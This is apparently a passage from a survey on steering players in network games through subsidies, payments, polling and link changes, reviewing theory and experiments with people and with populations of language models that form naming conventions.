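Suppose two linked players each have a standalone incentive of 1, and β, the strength of their influence on each other, is ¼. Without subsidies, each exerts 1.33 units of effort, and one more unit from either is worth 0.33 to the other. If the planner pays each player 0.33 per unit and lets them settle, each exerts 1.78 units, and one more unit from either is then worth 0.44 to the other. Repeatedly resetting the subsidy to this value brings it to 0.5 and each player's effort to 2. This maximises welfare because each player's own return on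 effort, including the subsidy, then equals the return to both players together.

This is an expensive way to raise welfare if the planner's money has other uses. She pays out 2 a round for a gain of 0.22, and efforts fall back if she stops paying.

The planner has to move more slowly than the players, so the ratio of her step size to theirs, ηₖ/γₖ, must shrink to zero. If γₖ = *k*^(−0.6) and ηₖ = *k*^(−0.9), her step is about an eighth of theirs after 1,000 steps. The players can then treat the subsidies as nearly fixed and settle close to equilibrium, so the externalities she measures are close to their equilibrium values. Each sequence of step sizes must also sum to infinity, so that neither process stalls early, and its squares must have a finite sum, so that random fluctuations die out.

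For any fixed subsidies, the game must have a single equilibrium that the players reach on their own, and the planner's objective must be strictly concave. Maheshwari and colleagues then give two conditions, either of which makes the subsidies converge to the right values. One requires that raising one player's subsidy increases the others' externalities, and that large enough subsidies or taxes can outweigh any externality. The other requires that some measure of the distance from the right subsidies keeps shrinking.

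They also consider a planner who wants players to choose particular efforts in a linear-quadratic game. The process converges if all the eigenvalues of *I* − β*G* have positive real parts, where *G* is the matrix of links. On the star, this holds for β between about −0.45 and 0.45, the same range that guarantees a single equilibrium.

In this case, once players have settled, the rule raises each player's subsidy by ηₖ times the gap between her target and actual effort. A planner who sees only efforts can follow it without knowing the links or payoffs.

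Suppose β is 0.2 and every standalone incentive is 1, so the hub exerts 2.5 and each leaf 1.5. The planner wants 3 from the hub and 2 from each leaf. Everyone is 0.5 short, so if ηₖ is ½, she starts by offering everyone a subsidy of 0.25. The hub then exerts 3.125, which is too much, and each leaf exerts 1.875, which is too little. The planner lowers the hub's subsidy and raises the leaves'. In the end the hub gets no subsidy and each leaf gets 0.4, because the leaves' extra effort is enough to raise the hub's effort to 3.

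Other objectives require more information. In the 2024 version of *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, by Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, the planner needs each player's marginal payoff at current play, but not the whole payoff function or the learning rule. To set road tolls, the planner only needs to know how many drivers use each road and how much one more driver would slow them. The paper gives a two-road example in which a planner who follows the gradient of social cost can stop at many bad tolls, while the externality rule's only fixed point is the optimum.

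Three papers reduce what the planner must know or observe. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), she does not need to know how much the equilibrium shifts when she changes the incentives. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), she estimates players' marginal costs from their responses to earlier incentives. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), she sets incentives each season using noisy observations.

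None of this would help in the best-shot game on the star. When only the leaves invest, the hub's investment would bring them no immediate benefit, so a planner following the externality rule would offer the hub nothing, and the players would not change their actions.

### Learning payoffs through payments

A planner who knows the payoffs of the no-regret learners described earlier can steer them at vanishing average cost. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a planner who doesn't know the payoffs can learn them first. She knows the players and their available actions. In each round she sets payments, sends each player a private signal, and observes how likely each player is to take each action. The results change little if she observes only the actions taken.

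A player's behaviour reveals only how her payoff differs between her own actions. The planner can learn that the hub would lose 0.5 by investing while a leaf invests, but not how much the hub values the leaf's investment. The planner can therefore work out which outcomes are equilibria, but not which has the highest welfare. To choose a target, she needs another source of information or an objective that does not depend on players' payoffs.

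If a player best responds, the planner could find each payoff difference by binary search, and ten offers would narrow a range of 1 to about 0.001. A no-regret learner may not react to a new offer straight away. If the learner has so far done better than any fixed action would have, she can choose badly for many rounds and still have low regret, so the planner may learn nothing about her payoffs from a refusal.

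The planner instead makes whichever action the player favours less attractive. If the player has two actions, the planner starts by offering 1 for each. After every round, she lowers the payment for the action the player favoured and raises the other by the same amount. The average payments converge to levels that leave the player indifferent between the two actions. For a hub that gets 1 from holding back and 0.5 from investing, these levels are 0.75 for holding back and 1.25 for investing. The difference of 0.5 is what the hub loses by investing. The planner pays about 1 a round while she learns this difference.

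The method works because the planner and the player are in effect playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. When both sides have low regret in such a game, their average play approaches equilibrium. With *m* actions and regret of at most *C*√*T* after *T* rounds, the number of rounds needed for an error of ε is of order

(*m*³ + *C*²*m*²)/ε².

Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds.

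With several players, the planner studies one at a time. She signals an action to each of the others and pays them 2 for taking it, then repeats this for every combination of their actions. The signals also separate what is being learned now from the player's past play, because the model assumes that players have low regret for each signal. Whether payments alone would be enough is an open question.

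The total number of rounds is polynomial in *M* and proportional to 1/ε², where *M* is the number of combinations of everyone's actions. Any method requires a number of rounds that grows at least roughly in proportion to *nM*, where *n* is the number of players. For 20 players with two actions each, *nM* is about 21 million.

That limit applies to games in general, and a planner who knows the network has much less to learn. On the star, the planner must learn 192 payoff differences if any player might affect any other, but only 42 if each player's payoff depends just on her own action and her neighbours'. If the planner also knows that it is a best-shot game in which the good is worth 1, she needs to learn only the six costs.

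After learning the payoffs to within ε, the planner pays each player at least 2ε more than she estimates is needed, to cover errors. Her average value, net of payments, falls short of the best achievable by an amount that shrinks as *T*^(−1/4). The best achievable outcome may include lasting payments, such as those that keep both hubs investing on the joined stars, if they are worth their cost. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) gives a game in which the planner cannot reach her target without such payments, even if she controls what players know.

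In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the planner alternates between learning and steering. Her recommendations improve as her estimates do, and the average payment still goes to zero.

### When the learning rule is unknown

A planner may know the payoffs but not how quickly players respond to them. In the stag-hunt experiments of Huang and colleagues, the players' learning rate averaged either 0.7 or 1.0. The table compares payment strategies designed for each rate with one that updates an estimate of the rate from the players' observed behavior. A strategy succeeds if the players end within 0.01 of the best total payoff.

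| Strategy | Success, slow learners | Cost, slow learners | Success, fast learners | Cost, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its estimate | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A planner who assumed that players learn quickly usually failed when they did not, and assuming that they learn slowly raised the cost by almost half when they learned fast. The adaptive strategy avoided most of these failures and most of the added cost.

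With many possible learning rules, keeping track of the probability of each becomes impractical. Huang and colleagues then spend the first rounds on payments chosen to tell the rules apart, pick the likeliest rule, and steer as if it were correct. If some payment always separates any two rules by at least ζ, on a standard measure of the distance between their predictions, the number of rounds needed to identify the right one with probability 1 − δ is of order

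log(*R*/δ)/ζ,

where *R* is the number of rules. Doubling the number of rules therefore adds only a fixed number of rounds. In a test with ten players and 59,049 possible combinations of player types, the method identified the types almost perfectly after 30 rounds, while random payments took more than 300.

The guarantee holds only if the planner's list includes the true rule. The planner also gets only one attempt with the real players, so she has to design the strategy using simulated ones.

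### Asking the players

The planner could also ask players about their payoffs and links. Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, consider a planner who sets subsidy rates for several activities, such as different fields of research, with the same rates for every firm. The best rates depend on each firm's private costs and on which firms learn from which. Their algorithm, Poll, gathers this information a little at a time:

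1. The planner picks a firm at random and starts two random walks from it, each moving from a firm to one that influences it. After each step, a walk continues with probability δ, the strength of spillovers between firms.
2. She records how many such neighbours each firm along the way has.
3. The first firm and those at the ends of the walks combine the current rates with their own costs and report the results.
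4. She moves the rates a small step in the direction these reports suggest.

No one needs a map of the network, and firms do not reveal their costs directly. On average, the reports correctly weight each firm's costs and position.

The first firm benefits from higher rates, so it may lie about its costs. Understating them makes the firm look keener to do research, but it also makes the firm appear to gain less from its neighbours' work, and this can lower the rates. If the firm reports its costs as ρ times their true level, its gain is proportional to

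(ρ − 1)(*c* − 1/ρ),

where *c* is larger when the firms on the walks have more neighbours. The firm wants to understate its costs if *c* is small and overstate them if *c* is large.

The planner therefore shows the firm several summaries of walks and tells it only that one is genuine. Suppose one summary implies that *c* is 0.4 and another implies that it is 2.5, and the firm's report must lie between half and double its true costs.

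| Reported costs | Gain if *c* = 0.4 | Gain if *c* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true level | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| True level | 0 | 0 |
| Double the true level | −0.1 | 2 |

A firm that judges each report by its worst case will tell the truth, because any lie could leave it worse off. An optimistic firm would report double its true costs, hoping for the gain of 2.

In simulations with 1,000 such cautious players, nobody told the truth without decoys, 50% to 59% did with random decoys, and everyone did with designed ones. Since the simulated players were cautious in the way the theory assumes, this confirms the calculation but doesn't show how real firms would behave. With weak spillovers and very varied costs, the designed decoys cut the average error in the rates from 227% to 0.6%. But with the strongest spillovers and least varied costs, the error was 8.9% with designed decoys and 8.6% without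 any, because strong spillovers make the estimates noisier.

Zhang, Parasnis and Amin also tested Poll on a network of 317,080 researchers linked by joint papers, with simulated costs. It came within 0.001% of the possible welfare gain after about 12,000 exchanges between pairs, while the other distributed methods that got this close needed 316 to 1,572 times as many. This was an easy test because the settings kept the best rates within about 4% of the starting rates. Designed decoys kept everyone honest as long as players gave the worst case a weight of at least 0.8 and the best case the remaining weight. The guarantee on the number of queries is much weaker on a large star, where one hub has far more links than anyone else.

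If the planner can charge firms, she does not need them to be cautious. She can charge the first firm for moving the rates away from their current and original levels, which makes a nearly truthful report its best choice. This assumes the firm cares only about the immediate change in rates, which is reasonable in a large network where the firm is unlikely to be asked again. To catch firms that lie out of malice, the planner can have the firms at the ends of the walks check the report against the first firm's observed effort.

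### Players who hold out for more

A player who understands the planner's rule may refuse an acceptable offer and wait for a better one. Suppose a one-off switch costs a player 0.5, and the planner raises its offer by 0.1 each round until she accepts. If she values each round 90% as much as the one before, she does best by waiting until the offer reaches 1.4. The planner then pays almost three times the true cost and overestimates it.

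The rule that raises subsidies whenever effort falls short has the same weakness. A leaf with a target of 2 could stay at 1.9, and her subsidy would rise without limit. A planner who knows the leaf's marginal payoffs would avoid this, because the externality rule would base the leaf's subsidy on what the hub is doing.

The no-regret assumption limits how long players can hold out. If a player's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, she can refuse an offer worth an extra 0.1 a round in at most 1,000 rounds, unless she did better than her best fixed action in other rounds. But the guarantees for no-regret learners do not cover a player who profits by refusing early offers to drive up later ones. She can have high regret, because regret compares her choices with always accepting the offers the planner actually made.

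People who use simple learning programs may still act strategically. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies people who let learning programs play for them and can pay one another's programs to change their actions. It calls a game stable if making no such payments is an equilibrium among the users. In an unstable game, the users' payments could work against the planner's.

Huang and colleagues come closest to modelling players who hold out for more payments. In their ten-player test, some players are "avaricious": they learn more slowly when payments are high, which prolongs the payments. The planner cannot identify these players using small payments, because they behave like everyone else until payments pass a threshold. After 30 rounds of exploration, the planner did almost as well as one who knew every player's type from the start. But the avaricious players follow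 a fixed rule that is on the planner's list of possible rules, and they do not adapt to her strategy.

A planner can weaken the incentive to wait by committing to a maximum offer, but she needs to know roughly what the switch costs. Competition between players also weakens this incentive. On the star where players choose between two programs, any two leaves are enough to start the cascade, so the planner can offer slightly more than 1 to the first two who accept. A leaf who waits may miss the payment and later switch without being paid. The hub of the best-shot star has a stronger bargaining position because no other player can serve everyone.

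## Experiments that changed people's networks or incentives

The theory mostly assumes that players switch to best responses, keep the links they are given and stay at a new equilibrium after payments end. Experiments with people support some of these assumptions better than others.

### Programs that offered to change links

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested whether changing the links between people can keep them cooperating. They recruited 1,024 people online and put them in 64 groups of 16, with about 30% of the possible links present at the start. In each of 30 rounds, a player had to either cooperate with all her neighbours or defect against all of them. Cooperating meant paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, while defecting cost nothing and gave nothing.

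After each round, about 5% of the pairs of players in a group were chosen at random. One player in each chosen pair could then cut the link between them or, if there was none, create one without the other's consent.

In most of the groups, each person also had a link to a bot, a simple program that played as a member of the group. Some bots offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a link with another person, and the neighbour could refuse the offer. Each row of the table shows the share of people who cooperated, averaged over eight groups.

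| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A link change chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that cooperated but offered no link changes did not prevent the decline. Neither did bots that copied their neighbour's last action.

Random offers kept cooperation steady and left it 32 percentage points higher than in the groups without bots. Offers to cut links to defectors added another 11 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from giving people more chances to change their links, regardless of which links the bots picked. The groups in the last row started with the lowest cooperation rate by chance, so part of their rise may be a return to the average of about 68%, but they finished well above it.

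The payoffs help explain why new links to cooperators did so badly. A link between a cooperator and a defector costs the cooperator 5 cents a round and earns the defector 10. When bots introduced defectors to cooperators, the defectors stood to gain by accepting, and more defectors then exploited the cooperators. Offers to cut links had the opposite effect, because a cooperator saves 5 cents a round by dropping a defector.

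In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis put a single bot with five links in each of eight groups. It followed a more flexible rule:

1. If a neighbour had defected, the bot dropped her and linked itself to a cooperator instead.
2. If a neighbour had cooperated but was linked to a defector, the bot suggested cutting that link.
3. If a neighbour and everyone around her had cooperated, the bot suggested a link to another cooperator.

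This single bot raised cooperation compared with groups that had no bot. By the later rounds, more than half of its interventions were suggestions to add a link to a cooperator. The same suggestion had failed when bots made it from the start, but it worked once clusters of cooperators had formed. As on the joined stars, a change that failed on its own helped when combined with others.

People responded in much the same way when Shirado and Christakis told them which neighbours were bots and which offers came from the bots. But the bots stayed in the game until the last round, so the experiment does not show whether cooperation would have lasted without them.

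### Students who chose their own study partners

The link changes in that experiment were hard to reverse because, in a 30-round game, a given pair came up for an ordinary link change only once every 20 rounds on average. Outside the laboratory, people can often undo a planner's changes whenever they like.

*From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) reports on the US Air Force Academy's attempt to design its students' peer groups. First-year students belong to squadrons of about 30 people, who live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and have little chance to mix with other squadrons. The academy had assigned students to squadrons at random for years, so the researchers could estimate how classmates affected one another's grades.

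In the earlier classes, students with low predicted grades did better when more of their squadron had high scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a university entrance test. When the share of such classmates was ten percentage points higher, these students' grades were about 0.046 points higher. The researchers then used an integer programme to design squadrons for the classes that entered in 2007 and 2008. The programme maximised the smallest share of high-verbal classmates that any student with low predicted grades would have.

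About 2,700 students took part, half in 20 designed squadrons and half in 20 random ones. The table shows how the design affected average grades, with students grouped by the grades the researchers had predicted for them.

| Students | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The loss for the bottom third is borderline significant (p = 0.055), so the design may have had no effect on them. But the data rule out the predicted gain fairly clearly, since only 39 of 1,000 simulations that assumed the original estimate was right produced a negative effect.

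Carrell and colleagues suggest that students undid the design by choosing their own companions. To make room for high-verbal students alongside weak ones, the programme had moved many middling students into separate squadrons, so weak students had more strong classmates but also more weak ones. A survey asked students to name their study partners and friends. The next table shows the difference in answers between weak students in designed squadrons and those in random squadrons, along with the difference expected if everyone had picked companions at random within their squadron.

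| Share of a weak student's companions | Difference if chosen at random | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Study partners who were also weak students | +12.5 points | +17.1 points |
| Study partners with high verbal scores | +10.3 points | +6.4 points |
| Friends who were also weak students | +13.5 points | +20.1 points |
| Friends with high verbal scores | +11.2 points | +0.4 points |

Weak students in the designed squadrons had many more high-verbal classmates to befriend but made almost no more high-verbal friends. The friendship data come from a survey that only about a quarter of students answered, and they were recalling their first year. However, the academy's roommate records for one of the two classes support the survey result. Weak students in designed squadrons were 9.5 percentage points less likely to choose a strong roommate, twice the gap that the mix of students would explain.

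The survey does not fully explain the fall in grades. Weak students in designed squadrons still had slightly more high-verbal study partners than those in random squadrons. Most of the 17.1-point increase in weak study partners came from the mix of students the planner had created, and only 4.6 points came from students' choices. Carrell and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out another explanation, that weak students benefit from having middling students around. In the earlier classes, some squadrons had few middling students by chance, and by four measures out of five their weak students did a little better than average. This counts against the second explanation, but the differences were small and there were few such squadrons.

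The main lesson for a planner is that the academy controlled only who could meet, while students chose which of those meetings became links. Predicting the result therefore required a model of how students choose friends, as in the theory of players who form their own links. The estimates from earlier classes included no such model. They described what happened when students sorted themselves within random squadrons, and that sorting changed when the makeup of the squadrons changed.

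A planner can test a change to links the same way she tests a change to actions, by asking whether anyone who could reverse it would want to. A cooperator who has dropped a defector has no financial reason to restore the link. A weak student placed with both strong and weak classmates may prefer the weak ones, and the academy's design gave her no reason to choose otherwise.

### A bonus that ended

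*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) is the most direct test of temporary payments. Groups of four people played the employees of a firm. Each chose how much effort to make, and the firm's output depended on the lowest effort in the group, which makes this a "weak-link" game. Each employee's bonus also depended on that lowest effort.

Suppose each unit of effort costs an employee in a group of four 5, and each unit of the group's lowest effort earns every employee a bonus of 6. If all four make the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone. Doing one unit less saves 5 but loses 6 in bonus, and doing one unit more costs 5 without raising the bonus. Every common level of effort is therefore an equilibrium, and everyone is best off at the highest.

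Brandts and Cooper started with a low bonus, and most groups fell to the lowest effort level. They then raised the bonus, and in some groups later cut it. Raising the bonus improved coordination, but a large increase worked no better than a small one. Groups that had reached higher effort mostly stayed there after the cut. The increase helped less, but still helped, when groups had failed to coordinate for longer. Restarting the game without changing the bonus did not help.

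Best-response dynamics correctly predict that high effort lasts after the cut, because it is still an equilibrium with the lower bonus. But they wrongly predict that the groups would never leave the lowest effort level. If the other three employees stay at that level, a fourth who does one unit more loses 5, whatever the bonus. The manager saw only the lowest effort in the group, so they could not pay one employee for going first, as a planner would on the star.

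Nearly all the employees still raised their effort when the bonus rose, whatever its size, and many who had held back at first followed the others in later rounds. A planner who relied on best-response dynamics would therefore have rejected a cheap policy that worked. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus worked mainly as a signal that it was time to change. This helps explain why its size hardly mattered, and it suggests that a public announcement can add to the effect of a payment.

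The result is encouraging for coordination games in which everyone gains from the move. It is weaker evidence about the best-shot star, where the hub would do better if the group went back to the old equilibrium. The weak-link game doesn't test whether she would keep investing after her payment ended, which would be a harder test of the theory.

### How many people it takes to change a convention

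A planner can place a few committed players in a group and wait for the rest to follow, instead of paying people. This is the idea behind control sets. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tried this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs. Both people in a pair saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name, even though nobody knew how large the group was or earned anything for group-wide agreement.

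The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and by the final round only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other members used the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. Two matched groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched to the new name.

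Both names pay the same, so a player who knew what everyone was doing would switch only after half the others had. Under control-set theory, steering a group of 24 would therefore require controlling 12 people, about twice as many as the experiment needed.

The difference arises because people saw only their own partners' choices. Suppose a player remembers her last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If a quarter of her partners are confederates and everyone else uses the old name, the chance that at least seven of the 12 used the new one is about 1.4%. That is small, but she gets a new partner every round, and each person who switches makes the next switch more likely. If 15% of her partners are confederates, the chance is only 0.07%, and those who switch tend to switch back before others join them. Because players can switch after happening to meet many confederates,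 a calculation that assumes they have full information can overstate how many confederates the planner needs.

The tipping point can differ from 25%. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, it rises with the length of people's memories, though it stays well below half. Their groups also mixed at random, so the experiment did not test whether a close-knit cluster can keep a new convention out. Nor did it test whether the new name would last once the confederates stopped using it, because they never stopped.

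*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied groups whose members' preferences gradually shifted away from an existing norm. Each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the penalty for differing from the group. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the groups, which is good support for the kind of rule that most cascade methods assume. When people could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived. Thresholds may therefore depend partly on penalties that the players create, and a planner who could lower those penalties might need to pay fewer people. The people who started a change tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others did, so they may be the cheapest to recruit.

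### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming experiment with language models instead of people. Each group had 24 or 48 copies of one model. Each copy saw its last few interactions and chose between two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added copies that always used the other.

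The share of committed copies needed to flip a group ranged from 2% (one copy in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned one letter even with no committed copies.

The two letters had identical payoffs, so a planner who knew only the payoffs would have wrongly predicted the same threshold in both directions. The copies showed no clear bias between the letters on their first move, but developed one as they built up memories of earlier rounds. After one history of two mismatches, a copy of Llama 3.1 chose Q 45% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose M 85% of the time.

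Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured how large a minority must be to move a population from one convention to another, for every pair in a larger set of conventions. They used a mathematical model of large populations based on the choices of several newer language models. In one case, a minority of 3% was enough, but the reverse move took more than 63%. Some direct moves were impossible with a minority of any size.

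A planner can sometimes get round such a barrier by first moving the population to a third convention that is easy to reach, and from there to her target. In some cases, each step needs a smaller minority than the direct move. In fewer than 10% of the possible two-step routes, even the two minorities combined are smaller than the one the direct move needs. Similarly, a planner can link any two best-shot equilibria through a chain of others, but here the detour can also save effort.

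Barrie and Törnberg argue that the models in the naming experiments may recognise a coordination game from their training data and reproduce the known outcome, according to *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). The reply points out that the models, when asked, answered that they were playing against a single partner. If each had followed the strategy it described as best and stuck to the first name that worked, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would never have agreed. The reply also argues that a model reproducing a known outcome would not abandon an established convention because a few copies were committed to a different one.

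This is good evidence against the claim that the outcome was scripted, but weaker evidence against the possibility that the models had learned a general habit of copying their partners, since that habit would also let a committed minority win. Either way, the thresholds are evidence about these models in this game. Flint Ashery and colleagues do not treat the models as stand-ins for people, and the spread in thresholds from 2% to 67% supports that choice.

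### How closely revisions follow best responses

People in the naming experiment came fairly close to best responding, given what they could see. Centola and colleagues modelled each person as choosing the name with the highest expected payoff, based on what her recent partners had chosen. With a memory of about 9 to 13 interactions, this rule correctly predicted 80% of choices. Other rules might do nearly as well, because when almost everyone uses the same name, predicting that people will repeat their last choice is usually right too. But the rule also predicted the tipping point, which is harder to do by chance.

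The language models reacted more strongly to their latest experience. After a match in the first interaction, a copy of Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time. Both are best responses for a player who expects the next partner to do what the last one did. As memories grew longer, the choice began to depend on the letters themselves, and payoffs alone no longer predicted it.

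For the weak-link game, Brandts and Cooper also tried three more elaborate models that allow for mistakes or gradual learning, including one with some forward-looking players. None reproduced the strong response to a higher bonus. Simulated employees who did not react at once tended to keep their effort low and bring the group's effort back down, whereas real ones raised their effort after seeing others do so.

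Cooperation games show the widest gap between best-response play and what people do. In the game that Shirado and Christakis used, a player with four neighbours saves 20 cents a round by defecting, whatever the neighbours do. Players who best responded to the current round would therefore all defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Yet about two-thirds of people cooperated at the start, and more than a third still did after 30 rounds without bots. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had more neighbours.

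Some of this may be foresight, since a defector risks losing links to cooperators later. Whatever the reason, people behaved as though the game were partly one of coordination, and were more willing to cooperate when their neighbours did. The bots worked because they changed whom people saw cooperating. A planner who simulated best responses would have predicted no effect from any of the link changes, so for games like this one she needs a rule estimated from how people actually behave.
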